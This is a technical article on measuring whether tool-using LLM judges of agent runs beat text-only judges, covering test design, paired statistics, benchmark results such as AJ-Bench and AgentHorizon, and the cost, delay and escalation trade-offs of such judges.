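1. Collect cases from the work the judge will actually do, with plenty of successes and failures, and include some that no tool should help with. Whoever labels them needs access to everything the tools can reach. If the labellers see only screenshots, a judge that opens the file and finds it empty will lose marks for being right.
2. Set aside some cases for writing the prompt and choosing the tools, and keep them out of the test.
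3. Use the same model, version and settings for both judges. Give both the same candidate, rubric and rule for doubtful cases, so that the prompts differ only in the paragraph that describes the tools.
4. Run both judges in the same harness, with the tools switched off for one of them. Restore the files, databases and applications before every run, in case the previous judge changed them.
5. Run each judge at least three times on every case. Count abstentions and unreadable verdicts instead of dropping them.
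6. Report false positives and false negatives separately, along with the number of verdicts that tools corrected and the number they spoiled.
7. Read a sample of the evidence behind the verdicts, including the correct ones.

If the budget allows, a third judge is worth adding. It can't call tools, but its prompt contains the output of a fixed set of checks, such as the contents of the folder the agent worked in. If it is as accurate as the tool-using judge, the extra evidence helps but letting the model choose its own checks adds nothing.

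### A worked example with 200 cases

In an invented example, a team tests a judge on 200 agent runs, each on a different task. Half of the runs succeeded and half failed. The judge gives the right verdict on 140 runs without tools and on 156 with them.

| Verdicts | Successful runs | Failed runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 73 | 55 | 128 |
| Wrong without tools, right with them (corrected) | 4 | 24 | 28 |
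| Right without tools, wrong with them (spoiled) | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Wrong both times | 14 | 18 | 32 |

Tools raised accuracy from 70% to 78%. Only the 40 changed verdicts affect the difference. If tools corrected $c$ verdicts and spoiled $s$ out of $n$, the gain $d$ and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{c - s}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{c + s - \frac{(c - s)^2}{n}}$$

Here $d$ is 16/200, or 8 points, and the standard error is 3.1 points. A 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, from 1.9 to 14.1 points. The tools probably helped, but the gain could be very small or nearly twice the measured one. If the team had ignored the pairing and treated the two scores as results from separate sets of runs, the range would have been −0.6 to 16.6 points, and the team couldn't have ruled out that the tools did nothing.

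The team would need at least 480 cases to distinguish a four-point gain from zero, with the same share of changed verdicts. The formula also assumes the cases are independent. Four runs at each of 50 tasks carry less information than 200 runs at different tasks, because a judge that misunderstands a task is likely to get all four runs wrong.

Some verdicts would have changed even without tools. Suppose the team runs the text-only judge twice and gets different verdicts on 14 of the 200 cases. Then about 14 of the 40 changed verdicts may have nothing to do with tools. This randomness shouldn't favour either judge on average, but it inflates both the corrected and the spoiled counts, by an amount the team can estimate from repeated runs.

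The breakdown of errors by type matters most for deciding whether to use the tools. With tools, false positives fell from 42 to 21 per hundred failed runs, while false negatives rose from 18 to 23 per hundred successful runs. That is a clear improvement for a team selecting training data. But if 90% of the runs in regular use succeed, the text-only judge would be right 79.6% of the time and the tool-using judge 77.2%, because the extra false negatives would outnumber the false positives avoided. With these error rates, tools lower accuracy whenever more than about 81% of runs succeed.

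### AJ-Bench

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) compared judges with and without tools on a wider range of agent work than earlier tests covered. The benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 trajectories.

| Area | Tasks | Trajectories | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 61 | 183 | people, for most; a vote among six models for 27 trajectories |
| Data systems (files and databases) | 42 | 229 | checking programs, followed by a manual check |
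| Graphical interfaces (office software) | 52 | 104 | checking programs, followed by a manual check of every trajectory |

For the data and office tasks, software replays the agent's actions to rebuild the final state of the files, database or application. The tool-using judge can inspect that state. For search tasks, the judge gets a web browser. The labels from the six-model vote are the weakest, because two of the voters, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also among the judges that the benchmark tests, and different models can make the same mistakes.

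Shi and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini (at low reasoning effort) and DeepSeek V3.2 both ways on the full benchmark. The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over three runs.

| Group | Trajectories | GPT-5 mini, no tools | GPT-5 mini, tools | DeepSeek V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek V3.2, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search (many items) | 27 | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| Deep search (several steps) | 156 | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
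| File systems | 129 | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Postgres databases | 100 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| PowerPoint | 42 | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Word | 24 | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Excel | 38 | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| Average | | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Tools raised F1 by an average of about 0.13 on a scale of 0 to 1. The paper's summary gives an overall F1 of 0.72 for judges with tools, which is GPT-5 mini's score. DeepSeek did better at 0.77. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.75 without tools, so switching to a stronger model can raise F1 as much as giving tools to a weaker one.

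The average gives all seven groups equal weight, so the three office groups make up three-sevenths of it even though they have only a fifth of the trajectories. Weighting the groups by number of trajectories would lower GPT-5 mini's gain from 13.4 points to about 9.5 and raise DeepSeek's from 12.9 to about 13.7.

F1 is also a generous measure here. The published error rates imply that about two-thirds of the deep-search items and roughly half of the cases in the other groups were correct, so a judge that accepted everything would have an average F1 of about 67, well above GPT-5 mini's score without tools. But the gain from tools doesn't depend on using F1. Balanced accuracy, calculated from the same error rates, also rose with tools, from 60.7% to 72.6% for GPT-5 mini and from 64.6% to 75.1% for DeepSeek.

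#### Where the gains were small

The smallest gain was on Postgres, where GPT-5 mini's F1 rose by 1.8 points. With tools, it accepted 35% of the failed database runs instead of 46%, but it also missed slightly more of the successful ones (29% instead of 26%), which offset part of the gain in F1. A log of database commands may already let a judge work out most of the result, leaving less for tools to add.

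With tools, DeepSeek's F1 on file systems rose by 12 points, entirely because it recognised more of the successful runs. It still accepted about half of the failed runs, the same as without tools.

Shi and colleagues give 95% ranges for each group. For GPT-5 mini, the ranges with and without tools don't overlap on deep search, but they do on Postgres, wide search and file systems. These ranges reflect only how much the score varied between three runs on the same cases, not the uncertainty from having few cases. In the Word group, which has about 12 successful runs, one changed verdict moves the share of missed successes by about eight percentage points.

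#### What else changed

The two judges received different prompts. On office tasks, the text-only judge was told to look for errors, inconsistencies and failures in the execution. The tool-using judge was given a much longer prompt and told to focus on the result, accept other ways of reaching it and trust clear signs on the screen.

That difference could account for part of the largest gain in the table. On PowerPoint, GPT-5 mini accepted about the same share of failed runs with tools (16%) as without (14%), but the share of successes it missed fell from 67% without tools to 29% with them. Either seeing the finished slide or a more lenient prompt would have this effect. To separate the two, someone would have to give the text-only judge the same advice on what counts as success.

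#### Ablations

More reasoning didn't reliably help the tool-using judges. GPT-5 mini averaged 72.4 at low effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. DeepSeek scored 77.3 without extended reasoning and 77.1 with it.

Raising the step limit helped DeepSeek in every group tested. The first few extra steps produced the largest gains, and the PowerPoint and Word tasks benefited more than the others.

The best input for the judge depended on the application. The researchers tested screenshots, the accessibility tree (a text description of the items on the screen), and both together. Screenshots alone worked best for Word, and the combination worked best for Excel. For PowerPoint, the tree alone did about as well as the combination.

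They also rebuilt the judge in ReAct, a framework in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action. They report that tool-using judges beat text-only ones in both frameworks, but in their own figures for wide search, GPT-5 mini in ReAct scored 51.1, almost ten points below the same model without tools. On PowerPoint, DeepSeek scored 95.2 in ReAct and 83.1 in the original framework.

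Finally, they tried four more models on three of the groups. Tools improved 11 of the 12 results. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose result on file systems fell from 69.8 to 62.7.

### Checking the evidence behind a verdict

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a judge used its tools well. Shi and colleagues sorted DeepSeek's errors by cause and found that it seldom skipped a necessary tool or picked the wrong one. In every group, at least 78% of its errors came from misreading a tool's output or drawing the wrong conclusion from accurate evidence. On deep search, wrong conclusions made up about 54% of the errors.

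In one case, an agent had to fix a neural network layer that expected 256 inputs instead of 512, but it changed an unrelated line. The judge read the whole file and focused mostly on that change. It never checked the size of the faulty layer, although its log would look thorough to anyone who only counted tool calls.

Another task was to find all files with duplicate content and move them to a new folder. The judge compared the files and found seven pairs of duplicates, with one copy from each pair left in its original place. It considered whether both copies should have moved, decided that leaving one was reasonable, and accepted the run. The official checking program requires both copies to move. Shi and colleagues count this as bad reasoning by the judge, but the instruction is ambiguous enough that a reviewer might question the program's verdict instead.

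A third error was mainly in how the verdict was recorded. An agent had to find a certain mathematics paper and rename its file, but it didn't rename any file. The judge looked for the renamed file, found that it didn't exist and concluded that the run had failed, but the system recorded a pass.

These cases suggest a way to do an evidence audit. A reviewer samples both right and wrong verdicts. For each one, the reviewer reads the requirement and the evidence the judge cited, but doesn't see the verdict, which could sway the assessment. The reviewer writes down which verdict the evidence supports, if any, then compares that with the judge's reasoning and the recorded result. The reviewer also needs a category for doubtful labels, such as the one for the duplicate files.

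The audit sample should include correct verdicts because a judge can be right for a bad reason. One of the *AJ-Bench* search tasks asks for films that opened on the same day in the United States and mainland China. The judge opened a page that the answer had cited for the American release date of *The Beekeeper*, but noted that the page confirmed the Chinese date. A later page listed both dates, which supported the verdict. Without that page, an auditor would need to check which country's date the first page gave.

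In the worked example, suppose the reviewer samples 40 of the tool-using judge's 156 correct verdicts and finds adequate evidence for 34 of them, or 85%. The judge then probably reached about 23 of the 156 without sufficient support, and it may be right less often on similar new cases. The team can test whether a verdict depends on the tool's evidence by changing a decisive tool result and running the judge again, as Li and colleagues did with Themis. If the verdict stays the same, the judge was relying on something else.

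### AgentHorizon

Results from a benchmark published in October 2026 are less favourable to tools. *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on long recordings of people using desktop software, with a median of 121 steps. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Swapping the recordings within a pair produces a failure that looks like a finished task. For example, one instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows someone drawing, colouring and exporting a pentagon.

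The benchmark has 523 successes and 850 failures after a review of the labels. The swaps make it hard to guess the answer from how complete a recording looks. When the researchers withheld the instruction, Qwen 3.6 27B accepted 519 of 524 recordings, successes and failures alike.

Each judge without tools received every screenshot and action in one request. The tool-using judges worked in harnesses built for coding agents, where they could search the action log and choose which screenshots to open. The table gives balanced accuracy on the 528 hardest cases for the eight models that Lù and colleagues tested with and without tools. The last column gives the average number of images a tool-using judge opened per recording across the whole benchmark.

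| Model | No tools | Tools | Harness | Images opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% | Codex | 11.9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% | 49.4% | OpenCode | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 69.2% | Codex | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% | Gemini CLI | 30.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 53.6% | 52.1% | Gemini CLI | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 69.5% | 64.6% | OpenCode | 5.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% | OpenCode | 6.0 |
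| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% | OpenCode | 1.0 |

Four models did better with tools and four did worse, though several of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. With tools, GPT-5.5 improved from recognising 56.4% of successes to 71.8%, and from 80.7% of failures to 90.0%. Qwen 3.6 27B recognised far fewer successes with tools, falling from 93.8% to 75.3%, and only slightly more failures, rising from 61.5% to 65.4%.

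Some models may have become less accurate with tools because they looked at too few images. Apart from Gemma 4 26B, which was no better than guessing with or without tools, the models that gained accuracy opened at least eight images per recording, and those that lost accuracy opened six or fewer. Gemma 4 31B opened one on average, though it had seen every step when it worked without tools.

#### Why the comparison is not causal

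These results don't isolate the effect of tools for any of the models, because several other things also changed. To fit a whole recording into one request, the researchers shrank each screenshot to 512 by 332 pixels. For some models, including both Qwen models and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they also merged every four screenshots into one image. A judge in a harness could open the original files. GPT-5.5 may therefore have gained from reading small text rather than from deciding where to look. A fairer comparison would give the text-only judge a dozen full-size screenshots chosen by a fixed rule.

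The harness also controls how much of the record the model sees at once and how it calls its tools. With the same prompt and cases, Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6% in Codex, 70.4% in OpenCode and 51.2% in OpenHands. The 20.4-point gap between the best and worst harness is almost three times the 7.2 points Qwen lost when it moved from a single request to OpenCode. GPT-5.5 scored 3.7 points lower in OpenCode than in Codex.

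The choice of hard cases may have exaggerated how much accuracy Qwen lost by using tools. Three open-weight models, one of them an earlier Qwen, each judged every case eight times with tools, and a case counted as hard if at most 18 of the 24 verdicts were right. This selects cases that are difficult for open-weight models with tools, some of which may be easier without tools. On the remaining 683 cases, which the three models usually got right, Qwen 3.6 27B was still more accurate without tools, but only by 2.4 percentage points (96.0% against 93.6%). Tools therefore probably did make Qwen less accurate in this set-up, but by less than the results on hard cases suggest.

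#### A failure case

In one recording, someone completes a project-management task in Trello and Slack but also posts an update to the organisation's #all-staff channel, which the paired instruction didn't call for. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the run, while GPT-5.5 rejected it. A judge that only checks whether the requested work exists will miss this kind of error, because the fault is an extra action.

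All the tool-using judges were bad at identifying such side effects. GPT-5.5 did best, but it rejected the run and named the right kind of mistake in only 24.1% of these cases. The measure is strict, since a judge that rejects the run but calls the mistake a misunderstanding gets no credit.

*AgentHorizon* also tests a narrower use of tools than *AJ-Bench* does. Its judges can reopen the recording but can't inspect the final state of the applications or files, as judges could in *AJ-Bench* and in the tests of VeriCUA on live machines. That may explain why tools helped more consistently in those tests, although the difference in prompts leaves the size of the gain in *AJ-Bench* uncertain.

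### RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench

Most published scores for judges come from tests with fixed pairs of answers. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs on chat, safety and reasoning, each with a preferred answer. RM-Bench has 1,237 items in which the error is subtle and the style of the answers varies, so a judge can't rely on presentation. JudgeBench has 620 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, each with an objectively correct answer.

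In the November 2026 version of their survey, You and colleagues compared five agentic judges with three text-only reasoning judges on all three tests. They took some of the scores from the original papers and produced the missing ones with public code.

| Judge | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | agentic | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 (should be 72.0) |
| Peng and colleagues' system | agentic | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
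| Multi-Agent Verification | agentic | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| VerifiAgent | agentic | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis | agentic | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Think-RM | text-only | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |
| RRM | text-only | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| RM-R1 | text-only | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |

You et al. conclude that agentic judges do not uniformly outperform text-only judges. On RM-Bench and JudgeBench, four of the five agentic judges score below all three text-only judges.

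The survey's JudgeBench score for TIR-Judge appears to be a copying error. The survey's RewardBench and RM-Bench scores are for the 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge-Zero, which compares answers in pairs. But its JudgeBench row, including the four subject scores, matches the results in the paper by Xu and colleagues for the 4-billion-parameter TIR-Judge-Distill, which scores answers one at a time. The corresponding JudgeBench score for the 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge is 72.0.

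With that correction, TIR-Judge leads the best text-only judge in the table by 4.3 points instead of trailing it by one. But the published percentages are consistent with a subset of only about 350 pairs, and at that size the margin of error on the difference is about seven points. The correction also does not improve the scores of the other four agentic judges, so the survey's general conclusion still holds.

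#### Differences between the systems

The table compares whole systems, which differ in much more than their tools. For example, Themis is a 2023 model. Multi-Agent Verification has several models check different aspects of an answer and adds up their approvals, so it is agentic only in the survey's broad sense. The same system can also get very different scores. The survey's version of Peng and colleagues' system runs its checks on small Llama and Qwen models. When Xu and colleagues ran the system on Qwen3-8B, it scored 69.7 on RM-Bench and 59.4 on JudgeBench, compared with 64.9 and 51.9 in the survey.

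Results for one model with and without Python are more informative, and Xu and colleagues provide them for pairwise judging.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.0 | 77.9 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-8B with Python | 86.2 | 77.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-8B with Python and training (TIR-Judge-Zero) | 89.1 | 83.7 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.4 | 81.9 | 75.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with Python | 90.1 | 80.9 | 74.6 |

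Adding Python without training slightly lowered both models' scores on all three tests. The improvement in the third row came only after training. Plain Qwen3-8B scores higher than every judge in the survey's RM-Bench column except TIR-Judge, which was built on it. Much of the spread in the survey's table therefore comes from the choice of base model.

#### What fixed pairs leave out

A judge comparing two answers has little to investigate, with no files to open, databases to query or applications to use. It can search for a fact, redo a calculation or run a program, but in many pairs the better answer depends on tone, safety or a chain of reasoning, where tools help little. Strong text-only judges already get over 90% of RewardBench right, which leaves little room for tools to improve accuracy.

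A judge that searched badly or misread a result can still pick the better of two answers by luck, or by recognising the more careful style, so its accuracy on pairwise comparisons doesn't show whether its evidence was sound. A judge scoring a single agent run has no second answer to compare with, so it has to establish whether the work meets the requirements, and it may have to abstain.

Fixed pairs of answers remain a reasonable test for a judge that will mainly compare answers, although You et al. warn that high scores may not carry over to choosing among new answers or to training a model. For agent runs, they recommend tests in which the judge can interact with the environment or inspect its final state. Evaluators should report what evidence each judge could access.

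## Budgeting cost and delay

Even when tools make a judge more accurate, a team has to decide whether the extra correct verdicts are worth the money and the wait. The cost of one verdict is roughly

$$C = R\left(E + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(p_{\text{in}} I_t + p_{\text{out}} O_t + f_t\right)\right)$$

The judge makes $T$ model calls. In call $t$, it reads $I_t$ tokens at a price of $p_{\text{in}}$ each and writes $O_t$ tokens at $p_{\text{out}}$ each. Any tool it then uses costs $f_t$. Setting up the environment costs $E$, and the team runs the judge $R$ times on the same case.

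The number of tokens read grows faster than the number of calls, because the harness normally resends the whole record with each call. Suppose the task and the candidate take up 5,000 tokens and each check adds 1,000. A text-only judge reads 5,000 tokens once. A judge that runs ten checks and then gives its verdict makes 11 calls, reading 5,000 tokens in the first, 6,000 in the second and so on up to 15,000, or 110,000 in total. It makes 11 times as many calls as the text-only judge but reads 22 times as many tokens. With twenty checks, the total is 315,000.

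Tools and environments can add costs beyond the listed model prices. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi and colleagues had the judge's own model summarise long web pages before the judge read them, which required extra model calls. For office tasks, they replayed each agent's run on a separate rented machine. They tested only two models with tools on the full benchmark because of the expense.

Repeated runs multiply most of these costs. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) reports that running a judge eight times on each case raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5% and cost five times as much as a single run.

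### Delay that more computers can't remove

If a judge needs twelve unrelated facts and each takes five seconds to fetch, it can fetch them all at once and wait five seconds. But it often needs the result of one check before it can start the next. In the "Boiler" note example, the judge has to find the notes folder before it can open the file. Twelve five-second checks that each depend on the one before take a minute, however many computers the team has.

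SAURON, the judge that pairs an investigator with a checker, combines both patterns. It groups requirements that probably need the same evidence and investigates the groups in parallel, but within a group each query can depend on the previous one. In a test by Sanayei and colleagues, SAURON took 17 minutes to judge ten agent runs one at a time, while Gandalf, another tool-using judge, took 71. When each system judged eight runs at once, SAURON was only about twice as fast.

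Faster tools would not help much if the model takes up most of the time. Sun and colleagues report that one VeriCUA pass on an Android phone took about 100 seconds. Writing the checks took about half of that, and evaluating their results took about a third. Inspecting the phone and reading its files together took less than ten seconds.

A delay of 100 seconds per verdict hardly matters in a one-off evaluation, because a team with 1,000 runs to judge can start 100 copies of the judge and finish in about 17 minutes. The delay matters more in reinforcement learning, where the model can't update until the judge has scored its latest batch of attempts. Even if every attempt in a batch is judged at the same time, a 100-second judge adds about 14 hours of waiting over 500 updates, compared with about 17 minutes for a two-second judge. Developers can let the model start its next attempts while the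 judge works, but the model then learns from attempts made by a slightly older version of itself.

Each update also has to wait for the slowest verdict in the batch. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6, as a text-only judge, took a median of 1.89 seconds per verdict, but one verdict in twenty took longer than 3.86 seconds. If delays are independent, a batch of 64 verdicts has a 96% chance of including at least one that slow.

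The delay from judging matters more when the agent's own run is short. On a trivial coding task in *Taming Scylla* (2026), the agent took 25 to 41 seconds and its three judges 128 to 178 seconds, so judging accounted for 77% to 86% of the total time. If the agent had worked for an hour, the same judging would have added less than 5% to that time. The three judges worked independently, so a team could run them at the same time to reduce the delay.

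### What the published comparisons measure

A reported saving means little without the alternative it was measured against.

| Judge | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VeriCUA | a judge that makes a single call | about ten times as many model and tool calls |
| VeriCUA, on a live phone | a checking script written by a model | 39,200 tokens and 97 seconds, against 16,200 and 60 |
| SAURON | Gandalf, also with tools | $298 against $388 for 100 runs |
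| SAURON | Autorubric, text-only | $298 against $76 for 100 runs |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | human experts | over 97% less time and money |
| TIR-Judge | several other judges | no added time per verdict |

VeriCUA's tenfold figure refers to the number of calls, not their price. On the OSReward recordings, one VeriCUA verdict used 345,000 to 378,000 tokens. Three simpler judges together used 33,000 to 35,000 tokens in four calls, so one VeriCUA verdict used about forty times as many tokens as the average simpler-judge call.

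SAURON cost only about four times as much as Autorubric, which saw just the agent's reply, and raised the F1 for finding unmet requirements from 0.65 to 0.96. Archipelago, which works from the differences between snapshots of the environment, was the most expensive judge compared, at $2,058. It scored 0.92, the same as Gandalf. Letting a judge choose what to read can therefore be cheaper than supplying everything that changed. Sanayei and colleagues attribute SAURON's lower cost to limits on how much each query returns.

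The 97% saving for Agent-as-a-Judge is the easiest of these figures to misuse. It is relative to paying experts to inspect code, and a text-only judge is also cheaper than experts. It doesn't measure the extra cost of tools.

Xu and colleagues found that TIR-Judge was faster than the judges they compared it with, which they credit to training examples that favoured short reasoning and few tool calls. This result applies to short Python scripts and can't be extended to judges that open web pages or restore a virtual machine.

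A team can spread the cost of training a judge over many verdicts. Training the larger TIR-Judge-Zero cost $690. Li, Miao and colleagues measured a cost of $12.18 per thousand verdicts from GPT-6, so $690 would pay for about 57,000 of them, though the trained judge also costs something to run.

### The price of an avoided error

Suppose a text-only verdict costs 1 unit and a tool-using verdict costs 10. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA was right 12.1 percentage points more often than the single-pass judge. For 100 verdicts, the tool-using judge costs 1,000 units instead of 100 and makes about 12 fewer errors:

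$$\frac{1000 - 100}{12.1} \approx 74 \text{ units per error avoided}$$

Using tools on every case is worthwhile if a wrong verdict costs the team more than 74 units. An error may cost much less than that on a leaderboard with thousands of entries, and far more if the judge decides whether an agent's change goes into a payment system.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed price ratio. Each avoided error costs about 25 units if tool-using verdicts cost four times as much as text-only ones, and about 320 if they cost forty times as much. The calculation also counts VeriCUA's abstentions as failure verdicts. If people review those cases instead, 18 of every 100 verdicts also incur the cost of a human check, but the team should end up with fewer errors.

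The money can also go toward a stronger model. In the same AndroidWorld test, switching the single-pass judge from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro raised its accuracy by only 1.3 points, probably because a better model still has no access to files that aren't on the screen. On recorded runs, where VeriCUA couldn't open files either, a stronger model closed most of the single-pass judge's gap with VeriCUA.

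### Sending only some cases to the expensive judge

A team can run a cheap judge on every case and send only a share $s$ on to a judge that uses tools. If the cheap judge costs 1 unit per case and the tool-using judge costs 10, the average cost per case is $1 + 10s$ units. When 26% of cases are sent on, the average is 3.6 units, compared with 10 for using tools on every case.

The ratio is based on VeriCUA's calls on computer tasks, but the share comes from a different study, of Findeis and colleagues' pairwise judge, which used a tool on 26.1% of chat and safety questions. That judge also had to fill in an assessment form for each answer before choosing, which cost extra. The 3.6 units are therefore an example of the arithmetic, not a forecast for any real system.

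The number of errors avoided depends on which cases the team sends to the judge with tools. If the team picked 26% at random, it would spend 260 extra units to avoid about three errors, or 83 units each. That is more per error than using tools on every case, because the team pays for both judges on the cases it sends on. If the 26% included nine of the twelve avoidable errors, each avoided error would cost about 29 units. Extending tools to the remaining cases would then cost 640 units for about three more avoided errors, or more than 200 units each.

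#### How many cases need the second judge

The best measurements come from pairs of text-only judges, so they show how well a judge's confidence signals when to use a second judge, but not what tools would add. Li and colleagues used JEV, a commercial service that returns a verdict and a probability for each option without writing any text, at $0.044 per thousand verdicts. When JEV's probability for its own verdict fell below a set threshold, GPT-6 judged the case instead. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested the same idea with Claude Opus as the second judge.

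| First judge | Second judge | Test | Sent on | Combined accuracy | Second judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV 1.13 | GPT-6 | RewardBench | 24.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| JEV 1.13 | GPT-6 | JudgeBench | 64.8% | 92.2% | 93.0% |
| JEV 1.13 | GPT-6 | two new sets, live | 74.2% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| Jev 1.14 | Opus | LLMBar | 10% | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| Jev 1.14 | Opus | JudgeBench | 60% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
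| pplx-decider 1.2 | Opus | LLMBar | 17% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | Opus | JudgeBench | 41% | 91.5% | 94.4% |

The share of cases that the first judge passes to a second one varies so much that a team can't use the figure from someone else's test. With a weaker first judge, Kev-4B, 80% of the LLMBar cases went to Opus.

Cases that the first judge passes on may also cost more than average. Across RewardBench and JudgeBench, Li and colleagues sent 31.5% of pairs to GPT-6 but paid 41.4% of what it would have cost to use GPT-6 for all of them. JEV's fee was tiny, so the pairs it passed on cost about 30% more to judge with GPT-6 than a typical pair. The same premium would raise the average cost in the 26% example from 3.6 units to about 4.4.

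Escalation shortens the typical wait only if most cases stop at the first judge, because the rest have to wait for both judges. In a live run on RewardBench and JudgeBench pairs, the median time fell from 2.10 seconds with GPT-6 alone to 0.27 seconds with escalation. On the two new sets, where three-quarters of the pairs went on to the second judge, the median barely changed, from 1.91 to 1.87 seconds.

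#### Confident errors

Cases on which the first judge is confident but wrong never reach the second. When JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, it was wrong on 1.8% of RewardBench pairs, 5.7% of JudgeBench pairs and 7.9% of difficult RM-Bench pairs, in which the worse answer was more elaborately written. The second judge may also fail to correct the errors that do reach it. GPT-6 misjudged 15 of the 75 JudgeBench pairs that JEV got wrong. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) likewise found that combining two equally accurate judges helps when they make different mistakes.

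The first judge's confidence is probably a worse guide to which cases need a second judge when the second judge's advantage is access to evidence. If an open note contains the right words, a text-only judge has little evidence that the app failed to save them. For tasks like this, the team should send every case of a given type, such as tasks that involve saving a file, to the second judge, even when the first judge's confidence is high.

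#### Setting the threshold

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) gives a formula for the confidence below which an agent should hand a decision to a person:

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

The threshold for handing a case over is $1 - c_\ell/c_w$, where $c_\ell$ is the cost of handing it over and $c_w$ is the cost of an error. If a tool-using verdict costs 10 units and an error costs 100, the threshold is 0.9. The formula assumes that the first judge's confidence is accurate and that the person who receives the case is always right. If the case goes instead to a second judge that is wrong on a share $e$ of the cases it receives, the threshold falls to $1 - c_\ell/c_w - e$. With $e = 0.1$, the team should send on only cases with confidence below 0.8.

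Teams set the threshold on a small labelled sample, which can be misleading. Li and colleagues chose theirs on 96 pairs, allowing a loss of up to two points on those pairs. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the second judge, that threshold lost 4.8 points on new JudgeBench pairs. A stricter rule required even a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points. With roughly 100 labels, it cut the chance of a larger loss from about 45% to about 5% by sending more cases to the second judge.

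Escalating uncertain cases to a larger model can also be more expensive and less accurate than running a smaller model several times. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, a smaller model that judged each case eight times reached 79.2% accuracy at 1.2 times the cost of one call to the full model. A scheme that sent uncertain cases to the full model reached 74.9% at 1.6 times the cost of one such call. The task was to pick the best of four replies, and rescoring only some of them rarely changed the winner.

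### Limits on calls and evidence

A limit on calls caps cost and delay, but it can end the search just before the decisive check. In tests by Shi and colleagues, the first few extra steps helped most, so a moderate limit loses less of the benefit than a very low one.

On OSReward, Sun and colleagues tested VeriCUA with a tighter limit. Its accuracy fell from 87.2% to 86.4% on the full set and from 70.4% to 68.7% on the hardest cases. They gave a single-call judge a comparable budget by running it ten times per case, which raised its accuracy from 82.2% to 83.5% on the full set and from 57.4% to 58.5% on the hardest cases. On these recordings, a short search was therefore more accurate than repeated readings of the same screenshots at a comparable budget.

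The team also has to decide what the judge does when the budget runs out. SAURON marks unresolved requirements as unmet, so a limit that is too low will produce false alarms. If the judge abstains instead, human review may use up the money saved on model calls.

Another way to reduce cost is to give the judge evidence that takes fewer tokens. On WebArena, VeriCUA used 252,000 tokens per run when it had both screenshots and text descriptions of the page. With the text alone, it used 178,000, but its accuracy fell from 80.0% to 76.7%.

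### Rules for stopping early

A stopping rule ends the search when further checks seem unlikely to change the verdict. On recordings, VeriCUA skips its third search if the first two agree on every mandatory requirement, which happens in about two-fifths of cases. That saves about 13% of the searches, but the third might have found a fault the others missed.

The system in *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) stops even earlier. It samples several answers to a question and skips verification if they all agree, as they did for 352 of 500 school mathematics problems. Verification averaged 1.36 seconds per problem, including the skipped ones. But if every sample contains the same mistake, the system will miss it.

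A team can also decide in advance which judges are worth calling. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, start with an empty panel and a set of labelled cases. At each step they add the judge that most reduces the panel's error on held-out cases, after deducting its cost. They stop when no remaining judge improves the result by more than a set threshold.

In one of their experiments, the judges predict whether programs that pass the public tests for a task also pass hidden ones. Running a fixed checking program costs 0.1 units and a model call costs 1. The chosen panel cost 1.52 units per case, compared with 6.10 for calling every judge, and was 99.0% accurate. Its squared error, which measures how far the predicted probabilities were from the true labels, was 0.0097, compared with 0.0059 for the best way of combining all the judges. Because the method considers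 one judge at a time, it can also miss two that help only when used together.

### Caching and reusable checks

Many model providers charge less for text that a model has recently read, as long as the beginning of the prompt hasn't changed. In the earlier example with ten checks, only 15,000 of the 110,000 tokens are new. If repeated tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the total cost equals that of 24,500 tokens at full price. Caching doesn't change what the judge reads, but it restricts how the harness can manage a long record. For example, VeriCUA keeps only the last eight images on recorded runs. Removing an older image changes the prompt from that point on, so everything after it may be charged at full price again.

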